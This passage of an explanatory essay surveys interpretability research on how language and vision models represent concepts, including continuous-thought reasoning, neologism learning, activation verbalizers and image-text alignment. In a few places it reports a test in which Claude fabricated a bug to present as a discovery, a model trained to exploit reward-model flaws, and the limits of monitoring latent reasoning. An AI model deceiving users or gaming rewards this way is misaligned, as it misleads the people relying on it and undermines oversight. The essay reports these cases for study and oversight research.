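To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in activations representing the right one. Patching in the full activation raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. A vector computed from the helix formula alone raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Deleting the helix dimensions damaged addition roughly as much as deleting the full activation.

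The helix only partly explains how these models represent numbers. It performed worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size (the activations' main directions of variation) on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which the model has no single method for addition and individual neurons apply rules of thumb. The two accounts could be partly compatible, because a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 could be responding to the part of the helix that repeats every 10.

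The experiment shows that the vectors for number tokens are more than arbitrary labels. The vectors for 27 and 37 share their positions on the dials of 5 and 10, and the model uses this structure to calculate. But every number tested had its own token, so the experiment doesn't separate number concepts from number tokens. A stricter test would patch the dial positions from "27" into a prompt that contains "twenty-seven", or into a prompt where the model has to count 27 objects.

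Calendars, like last digits, repeat in a cycle, so a circular code suits them. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that Engels and colleagues (2024) found that models represent the days of the week on a circle, which puts Sunday next to Monday. The spelling of "Tuesday" doesn't place it between Monday and Wednesday, so a model has to learn the order from how people use the words. The learned arrangement follows the calendar, but each day still has a name. Gurnee and colleagues compare their character-count curve to curves that earlier researchers found for dates of the year, colours ordered by hue, and years of the twentieth century.

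This geometry may explain why swapping number words in Claude worked so poorly. When the researchers swapped J-lens directions in questions about countries, the intended answer came first in 42 of 48 trials, compared with none of 48 for questions about number words. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the word directions, or the J-lens directions may match its number code poorly.

The second explanation has some support from Qwen, where directions found by averaging over problems with the same divisor changed the answer. Replacing the dial positions in the questions given to Claude would test that explanation properly. Until someone does that, the failed swaps aren't evidence that Claude's number concepts are independent of words, because they may have failed only because the J-lens is inaccurate for numbers. The earlier success with line lengths is consistent with this, since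 that experiment required Claude to report the number or use its spelling, which made it useful to represent the number as a word.

### Models trained to reason in vectors

All of these representations occur during ordinary text processing. For longer problems, language models usually write out their reasoning step by step, a method called chain of thought. The model chooses one token at a time, and the next input contains only that token's embedding. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each choice passes at most about 16 bits of information through the input.

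Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this restriction. Their method, Coconut, takes the model's last hidden state, the vector that would normally produce the next token, and uses it directly as the next input:

ordinary model: *h* → scores for all tokens → one token → its embedding → next input;

Coconut: *h* → next input.

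They call this vector a continuous thought. If the model could take either of two steps, the vector can carry information about both, whereas choosing a token commits the model to one. The model switches from words to vectors at a marker before the first continuous thought and back to words at a marker after the last.

The training starts with ordinary written solutions. At the next stage, one or more continuous thoughts replace the first written step, and at each later stage they replace another. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimizes at stage *k* as

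*L*ₖ = average of −log *p*(*s*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*ₘ | *h*ₖ, *x*),

where *x* is the question, *h*ₖ is the latest continuous thought, and *s*ₖ₊₁ to *s*ₘ are the written steps that remain. A continuous thought is useful to the extent that it helps the model predict these steps. Hao and colleagues emphasize that the training doesn't require it to contain the sentence it replaced. The model can therefore find a format unlike the written one, but it learns to do so from written reasoning, so the result is not pre-linguistic.

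"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" tests Coconut on GPT-2 with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles designed for the paper to require planning. A simplified example might be: "Every blick is a dax. Every blick is a wug. Every dax is a fep. Every wug is a zorp. Tom is a blick. Is Tom a fep or a tolm?" The correct path goes from "blick" through "dax" to "fep", so a model that writes "wug" first is on a path that doesn't lead to the answer.

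GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning often stated links between categories that did not exist, or followed valid links to the wrong category. Coconut became more accurate as continuous thoughts replaced more of the written steps, and it made fewer errors of both kinds. Continuous thoughts also improved accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but Hao and colleagues claim an advantage over written reasoning only for logic tasks.

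"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" interprets the ProsQA result as a search that keeps several paths open and gradually eliminates the wrong ones. The paper examines this by making the model switch back to words after a given number of continuous thoughts and looking at which steps it writes next. This can show that a vector leaves several steps possible, but a model that was unsure which step to take would also spread its probability over several options. Establishing that the model is searching would require finding the separate paths in the vector, changing one of them, and seeing the answer change accordingly.

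A continuous thought can be translated into a list of words because the vector comes from the end of the network and, as Hao and colleagues point out, one can still compute token scores from it. Coconut's vectors therefore start out in the format closest to the vocabulary, even though the model no longer has to choose a word. But any vector produces such a list, so a list that includes "dax" and "wug" would be evidence of a search only if changing the vector along the directions for those words had the effects a search would predict.

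Another method, CODI, ties the vectors more directly to written reasoning. It trains a model that reasons in vectors to match, at particular steps, the hidden states of a teacher model that reasons in words (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). The vectors' structure therefore comes partly from a representation of written text, even if they have no exact translation into words.

Continuous thoughts may not carry reasoning at all. Each one gives the model another round of computation before it answers, which could improve the answer regardless of what the vector contains. Hao and colleagues mention two results that make this a serious possibility. Goyal and colleagues (2023) improved a model's performance on various tasks by training it with added pause tokens, which have no meaning of their own. Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that filler such as a row of dots helps on problems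 whose parts a model can work on in parallel. Outperforming a model that answers immediately therefore does not show that the vectors contain intermediate steps.

Exchanging vectors between puzzles would give stronger evidence. If the vector from a puzzle about Tom contains "Tom is a dax", putting it into a puzzle in which he is a wug should change the later steps in a predictable way. An unrelated vector of the same size should only disrupt them. If both replacements had the same effect, or neither had any, the vector would mainly be providing extra computing time. The spider and ant experiment in Claude met a similar standard, but for a step within ordinary processing.

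Recurrent-depth models, also known as looped transformers, add computation by passing the activations through the same group of layers several times before choosing a token. This lets them take more steps without writing a longer chain of thought. But improvement with more passes would not show that the intermediate vectors are non-verbal. A vocabulary lens might reveal familiar words after each pass, just as the J-lens reveals intermediate results when an ordinary Claude model does arithmetic.

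All this limits what an overseer can learn by reading a model's words. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts leaves no written record of that reasoning, and a lens may miss information in an unfamiliar format, as the J-lens missed the character count while Claude was breaking lines. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explicitly does not claim that monitoring with the J-lens is sufficient. Training could make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it no longer involves the word directions, and a plan might depend on a concept that has no single-token name.

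Such monitoring can still reveal what the written text doesn't. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the J-lens as Claude wrote that it would "add" something, before its text contained any word suggesting deception.

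## Concepts that have no word

Some of Claude's features respond to things that have no single English word, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. A vocabulary lens can't reveal such concepts, so researchers need other methods to find and name them.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate them. People could use a new word to teach a model something they care about, or to name something the model already distinguishes.

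### Teaching a model one new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B by adding one token, such as "~short", to its vocabulary. The token's input vector started as a copy of the vector for a neutral word, "accurate" or "single". Each training example contained a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", along with a short answer and an ordinary one. Training adjusted only the new vector, to make the short answer more likely relative to the ordinary one.

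Because the model is frozen and one vector can't hold the skill of flattering people or answering wrongly, the model must already have been able to do these things, and the new word only has to trigger them.

The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and training answers that the new word closes:

gap closed = (*x* − ordinary) / (training − ordinary).

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. A word that lowered the average to 7.0 would score (7.0 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 86 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means the answers went beyond the training average.

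The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant, which they call self-verbalization. Although the training examples contained no definitions, the word for wrong answers was described in Gemma's output as standing for "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the new word with its description and measured whether the behaviour returned, a test called plug-in evaluation. The longer descriptions came from the answers to a twelve-question questionnaire, which the researchers condensed into one instruction using a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

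| Behaviour | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
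| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, but they are not purely Gemma's account of its own concept. Each question also included a request for, say, a flattering answer, so Gemma's replies could display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have responded to how often Gemma used the word. A stricter test would give Gemini only descriptions written in an ordinary style.

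### Synonyms that only a machine would offer

In an early test, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word. Gemma offered "no", "lack" and "absence", and falsely claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a recipe for tiramisu shrank to little more than mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

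The paper's data are evidence against the explanation that any out-of-place noun makes a model terse, because "a record answer" is just as odd and left the average at 42.8 sentences.

The starting word may explain some of the other synonyms. The vector for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The vector for using "like" began as "single", and Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect on how often it used "like". "Lack" is harder to explain by the starting word, since it has little to do with "accurate". Repeating the training from several different words would separate the effect of the starting word from what the vector learned.

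Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B. A new word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, and one for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69.2 per cent. When asked what the second word meant, the model sometimes produced words that don't exist, such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". The researchers suggest that these may have been failed attempts to output the new token, which the model had seen only in questions, so they need not be names for a concept that English lacks. A plain English instruction also closed more of the gap than the second word did, at 85.7 per cent, so this concept hardly needed a new name. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, have since trained an output row for a new token as well, so that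 a model can write the word as well as read it.

It's also unclear how far these vectors behave like words. Training tended to make them unusually long. Hewitt and colleagues tested requests that combined two new words, using five of the behaviours. When they had trained each word in one fixed sentence, these requests closed only 52 per cent of the gap. Training with varied sentences raised this to 76 per cent.

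Most of the behaviours have ordinary English names, so these experiments mainly show that a model can attach a new label to something already nameable. The closest case to a nameless concept used a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. This definition doesn't explain how to write such an answer. With the new word, 66.7 per cent of Gemma's answers met the standard, compared with 28.1 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The plug-in scores cover only the seven simpler behaviours, so they don't show whether Gemma could have described this concept in words.

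### Chess concepts from a system without language

Neologism learning starts from examples, so someone must already have identified the concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that nobody had identified. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or any text, so its concepts can't have come from words.

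AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the activations along the line of play it preferred, *z*⁺, and along a worse line, *z*⁻. They then looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*.

Such a vector represents something that the better plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something that the better plan avoids.

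Many of these vectors apply to only one position or match ideas that players already know, so two filters followed. The first asked whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter measured novelty by rebuilding each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's activations on two sets of games:

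novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's own games account for the concept better. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts without being given a name or definition for any of them. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved a new set.

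| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

"Correct" means choosing AlphaZero's move. Each player attempted 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the percentages represent a rise from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. The two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without studying AlphaZero's lines. On one concept, a player chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson but not afterwards.

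The lessons consisted of moves, but the players and researchers could say a good deal about the concepts once they had seen them. In one puzzle, White first attacks with the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreats the bishop to its natural square. The advanced pawn leaves a weakness that makes a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description is loose and probably wouldn't have taught anyone to find the move, but the example shows that a concept can arise without language, have no name, and still be partly describable.

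### Letting a model describe an activation

A language model can also write the description. *Patchscopes* (2024) provided a general framework in which a researcher patches an activation into a second prompt and lets a model continue the text. The prompt might ask what the inserted item is, and the answer can be a phrase or a sentence. The experiments in which Llama-2 repeated a word from a single vector, or defined a concept averaged over languages, follow this pattern.

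Models get better at interpreting activations with training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, another model had learned to hint at a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The trained oracle identified both the word and the aim of the hinting game from that model's activations.

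An oracle can answer correctly without detecting a concept in the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Like a probe, it could identify a negative film review from the word "awful" alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text. Researchers should therefore compare descriptions with what a reader would guess from the text alone.

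An oracle also answers only the questions people think to ask, which is a drawback when the aim is to find unfamiliar concepts.

### Through text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need questions. It uses two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, produces an activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for matching the original closely.

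This goal doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained. If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *m* the average activation, then

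fraction explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *m*|²).

Suppose activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from the average activation, *m*, and reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15. The fraction explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A reconstructor that returned *m* for every text would score 0, so a description raises the score only by capturing how an activation differs from the average.

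For three Claude models, the score was around 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The remaining 20 to 40 per cent may include noise, meaning variation that the model never uses, and information that the verbalizer left out or the reconstructor misread, so it would be a mistake to call it non-verbal. The share left out or misread can be large. In Gemma 3 27B, further training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71, so text could carry more than half of what it had first missed.

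The rest may include non-verbal content, such as the exact position on the curve that Claude uses to count characters. The score can't show whether it does, nor can it show how much the missing part matters, because a small share of the variance can control an answer. A better test would put the reconstruction into the running model in place of the original activation and check whether the model still breaks lines at the right column. If it didn't, the researcher could add the count to the description in words and try again. If the model then broke lines correctly, the verbalizer had left out something that words can express.

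Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a couplet in which Claude planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and replaced the activation at the end of the first line with the reconstruction from the edited description. In Claude Haiku 3.5 this consistently produced "mouse". In Claude Opus 4.6 it changed nothing, perhaps because they had chosen the wrong layer. Adding the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions worked about half the time in Opus.

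### Catching invented descriptions

A description can be false even if it allows a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. A library's shelf mark picks out one book in the same way, without describing its contents.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the distinction. In 40 conversations, the true account of an activation gave a better reconstruction than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. However, the paper concludes that reconstruction "tracks wording, not truth", which makes it a poor way to distinguish a true account from a fluent one with one false claim.

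This is compatible with a result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and concluded that the text contained little hidden code. A paraphrase keeps the topic, and a false detail can too, so neither need change the reconstruction much.

Invented details are common. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a reference to a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. Readers can easily catch such errors by checking the passage. Across many texts, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too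 much to determine whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced it with several extensions, though they also found that prolonged training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

These checks apply to claims about the text, but testing a claim about what the model is thinking requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's activation, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the original activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more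 often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the answer. This makes it better evidence than the rhyme, where "mouse" appeared in the edited text. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but argue that it need not be a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could respond in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile and did not reappear when the researchers used Claude's public interface.

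### Nameless or indescribable

Free text can express concepts that no single word covers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea behind the habits. The verbalizer's descriptions expressed that idea in a phrase, identifying the chocolate habit as a case of "known reward model biases". However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model, so it may have drawn on its own memory of that training.

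Whether a concept has a word depends on the vocabulary, and people can coin a word for a concept that lacks one. A concept would be indescribable only if no phrase or explanation, however long, could convey it. No activation is indescribable in this literal sense, because someone could list its numbers. That list would allow a perfect reconstruction of the activation but would not explain what it represents.

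A more useful standard is whether someone given the description can apply the concept to new cases. Plug-in evaluation tests this for models, and the chess study tested it for people, using examples instead of a description. Gemma's description of short answers meets this standard. Its one-word synonyms for using "like" do not, but that behaviour is easy to describe, so the failure is due to Gemma rather than the concept.

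The same caution applies to content that a model can't report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, inputs that a model has learned to respond to in a special way. A model might be unable to state its trigger even though other methods can detect it. The trigger would then be non-verbalizable for that model, but a researcher who found it could describe it in a sentence. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the neologism work by one of its authors, acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out when a model will succeed in describing what it has learned.

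A harder case for both methods would be a concept found inside a model rather than chosen by a researcher. Researchers could train a new word to evoke the concept, confirm that the word works in unfamiliar sentences, and then try to evoke the same concept with descriptions from the model, other models and people. If the word kept working but every description failed, that would be evidence that the concept is hard to put into words, not just that it lacks a name.

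## Images, perception and models trained on text

A photograph can show a spider without naming or describing it. If a model that learned about spiders from text can recognize one in a photograph and apply what it has read, then words aren't the only way to reach its concept of a spider. The form the concept takes inside the model is harder to determine, because a vocabulary lens returns words for any input.

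### Word readouts from inputs that aren't sentences

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, J-lens readouts showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized a face. In another example, the readouts included the biological function of a protein when Claude had seen only its sequence.

Both inputs seem to have reached the model as ordinary tokens, not as photographs. The researchers write of "an image of a face" in their introduction, but in the appendix they call what is apparently the same example an ASCII face, meaning a drawing made of keyboard characters. *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies the study, includes a demonstration with such a face. At the character "^", the readout is "nose", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic says that Claude read the "raw letters" of the protein sequence.

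The examples show that Claude can get from a pattern of symbols to a concept that the symbols don't spell out, but not that it represents the concept as a word. A readout can give a word for a concept even when the model has no words, as with image classifiers. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, sorts pictures into 1,000 numbered classes and never receives any text. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed J-lens vectors for 19 such classifiers, with one vector per class where a language model would have one per token. A readout from these vectors could include the word "elephant", but only because people gave that name to one of the numbered classes.

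### How a picture enters a language model

Many vision-language models consist of a language model, a separate vision encoder and a small network that connects them. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector *v*ᵢ for each one. The connector converts each *v*ᵢ into a vector *p*ᵢ of the size that the language model expects, and these vectors go in front of the embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ of the text:

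input = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where *p*ᵢ = connector(*v*ᵢ).

"Patch vectors" is a clearer name for the *p*ᵢ than the common "visual tokens", because they don't come from a fixed vocabulary. In the simplest training method, the system learns to write captions while only the connector's weights change, so the language model keeps the weights it had after training on text.

The connector between the image encoder and the language model can be as simple as a linear map, as in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), an early example. When asked what a cat in a photograph was sitting on, some versions of the system correctly answered a suitcase, and others said a book or a laptop. A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix the encoder's dimensions, but it can't recognize a suitcase. The encoder must already have done that, and the language model must already have had a representation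 that the result could be mapped to.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentLens* that the connector usually doesn't turn an image patch into something like a word's embedding. They built nine models by connecting each of three language models to each of three vision encoders, and also examined six existing vision-language models. To interpret a patch vector, they compared it with vectors that the language model had produced for words in about three million captions. For example, the nearest match to a patch of a church tower was "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". They then used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five nearest words fitted the patch, its surroundings or the rest of the picture.

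By this measure, 68 per cent of patch vectors were interpretable on average, compared with 32 per cent using the input embedding table and 24 per cent using the logit lens. Even before the first layer, the patch vectors tended to be closer to word vectors from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16, than to the input embeddings of words. At that depth, a word's vector contains information from its context, and the model has usually finished combining tokens into words.

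The 68 per cent figure needs some caution because all the comparison words came from captions. LatentLens therefore always returned something that might describe a picture, whereas the other two methods could return fragments and punctuation. It would help to know how often the judge, GPT-5, accepts words taken from a different photograph. However, GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with those of human judges on 1,020 examples, and the results barely changed with a linear connector or with shorter training captions.

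One of the encoders, DINOv2, was trained only on pictures. Its patch vectors were about as interpretable as the others, although the captions produced with it scored lower (an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the two encoders trained with text). The connector still learned from captions how to map each vector to language. The DINOv2 result is evidence that a network can learn from pictures to distinguish things in a way that a simple connector can later match to language.

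Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the language model uses what they read from the patch vectors. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, came closer to such a test by extending the J-lens to the vision encoder. At first the same uninformative words ranked near the top for every picture, so they subtracted the average vector over a set of ordinary photographs. They could then change the answers to multi-step reasoning questions by swapping concepts along the lens's directions. The effects were generally larger when they represented a concept by a set of tokens instead of its name alone, which suggests that the name's direction covers only part of what the model uses.

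A readout at an image patch can also pick up words from the question. In *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a forum post about the model LLaVA, the word for an object missing from the picture ranked about 430th in the vocabulary, but rose to 111th when the question mentioned the object. Words for objects in the picture ranked far higher, so the readout mostly reflected the image, but a weak match could have come from the question.

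### Do vision and language models converge?

Simple connectors might work because vision and language models already represent things in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they do, and that the similarity increases as the models get larger. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality.

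Vectors from two networks can't be compared number by number, since the networks have different dimensions. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Take a set of pictures with captions. For item *i*, let *A*(*i*) be the *k* other items whose pictures are closest to it in the vision model, and *B*(*i*) the *k* whose captions are closest in the language model. The alignment score is the average overlap:

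alignment = average over *i* of |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*.

If three items appear among both the ten whose pictures are nearest to an owl's picture and the ten whose captions are nearest to its caption, the owl scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbors (*k* = 10) and 1,024 items, and found that language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million items, and the link between a language model's ability and its alignment became much weaker. This is probably because an owl's nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are other birds, so two models can align by sharing broad categories. A million items include many owls, so alignment also depends on which owls each model represents as most alike. Pictures and captions may differ a good deal at that level of detail, because a caption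 leaves out most of what a picture shows.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) defends part of the original claim. The trend continued in newer models as long as the captions were clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models could align better than models trained to match pictures with text, but their alignment was still much weaker than that between two vision models or two language models. "Convergence" therefore means that the representations are becoming more similar, though they are still quite different.

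*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the shared structure also reflects subtle distinctions in human judgements. This makes the structure less likely to be an accident of the similarity measure, but it doesn't show whether the structure is independent of language, because the people making the judgements can both see and speak, and people also wrote the captions.

### Moving a word's vector into a picture

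Two models could have similar neighbours and still use their vectors differently. Murphy and Brostow tested this by intervention. They started with the J-lens vectors for 1,446 words in a language model, *v*(*w*), and for the same words in the visual part of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, *u*(*w*). They then found the rotation *R* that best lined up the two sets, by minimizing

Σ |*R* *v*(*w*) − *u*(*w*)|².

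A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can succeed only if the words already form a similar pattern in both models. The test used words left out of the fitting. The researchers took a photograph with a dog in each half. To turn one dog into an elephant, they added *R*(*v*(elephant) − *v*(dog)), at a suitable strength, to the patch vectors in that half only, then asked what was in each half.

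| Change to one half of the picture | Model names the new object in that half |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| Rotated vector from another language model | 92% |
| Same method, with the words mismatched during fitting | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL's own vector | 100% |
| Real photograph of the new object | 90% |

These figures cover 24 pairs of objects and four source models, three of which had been trained only on text. Changing one half didn't change the answer about the other half, so the vector didn't simply make Qwen3-VL more likely to say "elephant". It also affected answers to questions that didn't mention the object's class, such as questions about its visible features. These answers fit the new object 74 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without the change. However, adding the same vector to a plain grey image made the model report the new object 26 per cent of the time, so part of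 the effect comes from making the model more likely to say the word.

Simple facts about word use account for some of the success. Murphy and Brostow ran the same test on whole pictures with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words near it. GloVe vectors changed the answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for J-lens vectors cut to the same number of dimensions. Text alone evidently contains a lot of information about which things are alike, even when each word has a single fixed vector.

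Qwen3-VL's training on pictures paired with text could have created the match. The ImageNet classifiers had no such training, and the effect on them was much smaller. A rotated word vector raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold, but on a logarithmic scale this was only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own vector. About two thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes. The effect was positive for all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, and was about as strong in the other direction, from classifier to language model.

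This is good evidence that some relations between concepts can be learned from either pictures or text. It is weaker evidence that they can be learned without labels, because people chose the 1,000 classes and most have ordinary names. The activations of DINOv2, which was trained without labels, resembled those of language models, but its J-lens vectors did not. Labels may supply much of what the vectors share. Or the test may have been unfair to DINOv2, which has no classes of its own and needed a classifier added after training to compute the vectors.

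### Visual details without names

If a vision-language model relies on words, it should have trouble with things it can see but not name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Need Words* by marking a point in one picture and asking which of four marked points in a second picture matched it. Some points were on parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others were on parts without a familiar name, such as the place where two tubes of the frame meet. They also used common shapes and random squiggles, and the faces of celebrities and of people who don't exist.

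They compared the model's answers with a method that doesn't use those answers, but instead chooses the option whose vector at the marked place is most similar to the reference's. The table gives the percentage correct for Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would score 25%.

| What the model had to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Comparison of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
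| Part without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shape | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggle | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Face of a known celebrity | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown face | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The vectors for the squiggles contained enough information to get 86.1 per cent right, but the model's best score was 57.1 per cent. Written reasoning made the model less accurate, apparently because it invented descriptions of the squiggles and relied on them. When the parts had names, the model often wrote the name and looked for the same part in the other picture.

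The unnamed items were also somewhat harder for the vector comparison, so names don't explain the whole difference in accuracy. The gap between the vectors and the best answer is more informative. It was 3.3 points for named parts and 13.7 for unnamed ones. Familiarity could still matter, because a model that can name a star has also seen many stars. Shahgir and colleagues addressed this by teaching models arbitrary names for new shapes, which substantially closed the gap. The training also gave the models extra practice with the shapes, but the result makes an explanation based on names more plausible.

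The models had information about the shape in a non-verbal form but mostly failed to use it, whereas Claude used a count of line length without putting it into words. The difference may come from what training rewarded. Predicting line breaks requires a count, but a model can usually caption pictures and answer questions about them by naming what is there.

Further training on the matching task supports this explanation. It improved the models more than teaching them names did, even though the logit lens then showed less difference between the words associated with each shape. The models had learned to compare the shapes directly, so their dependence on names came from training rather than from the architecture.

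People can see that two squiggles match without having names for them. Shahgir and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which vision-language models failed visual tasks that three-year-olds find easy. Children that age have spent years seeing and handling things, often without anyone naming them, while a model that learns about pictures mainly through captions has had no similar practice.

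Adding pictures gives a language model information that text leaves out, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Huang and Wang followed a model through training and found that concepts from the pictures became readable in its activations early. The model only later became reliable at selecting the concept that a question asked about.

### Would a model that draws think in pictures?

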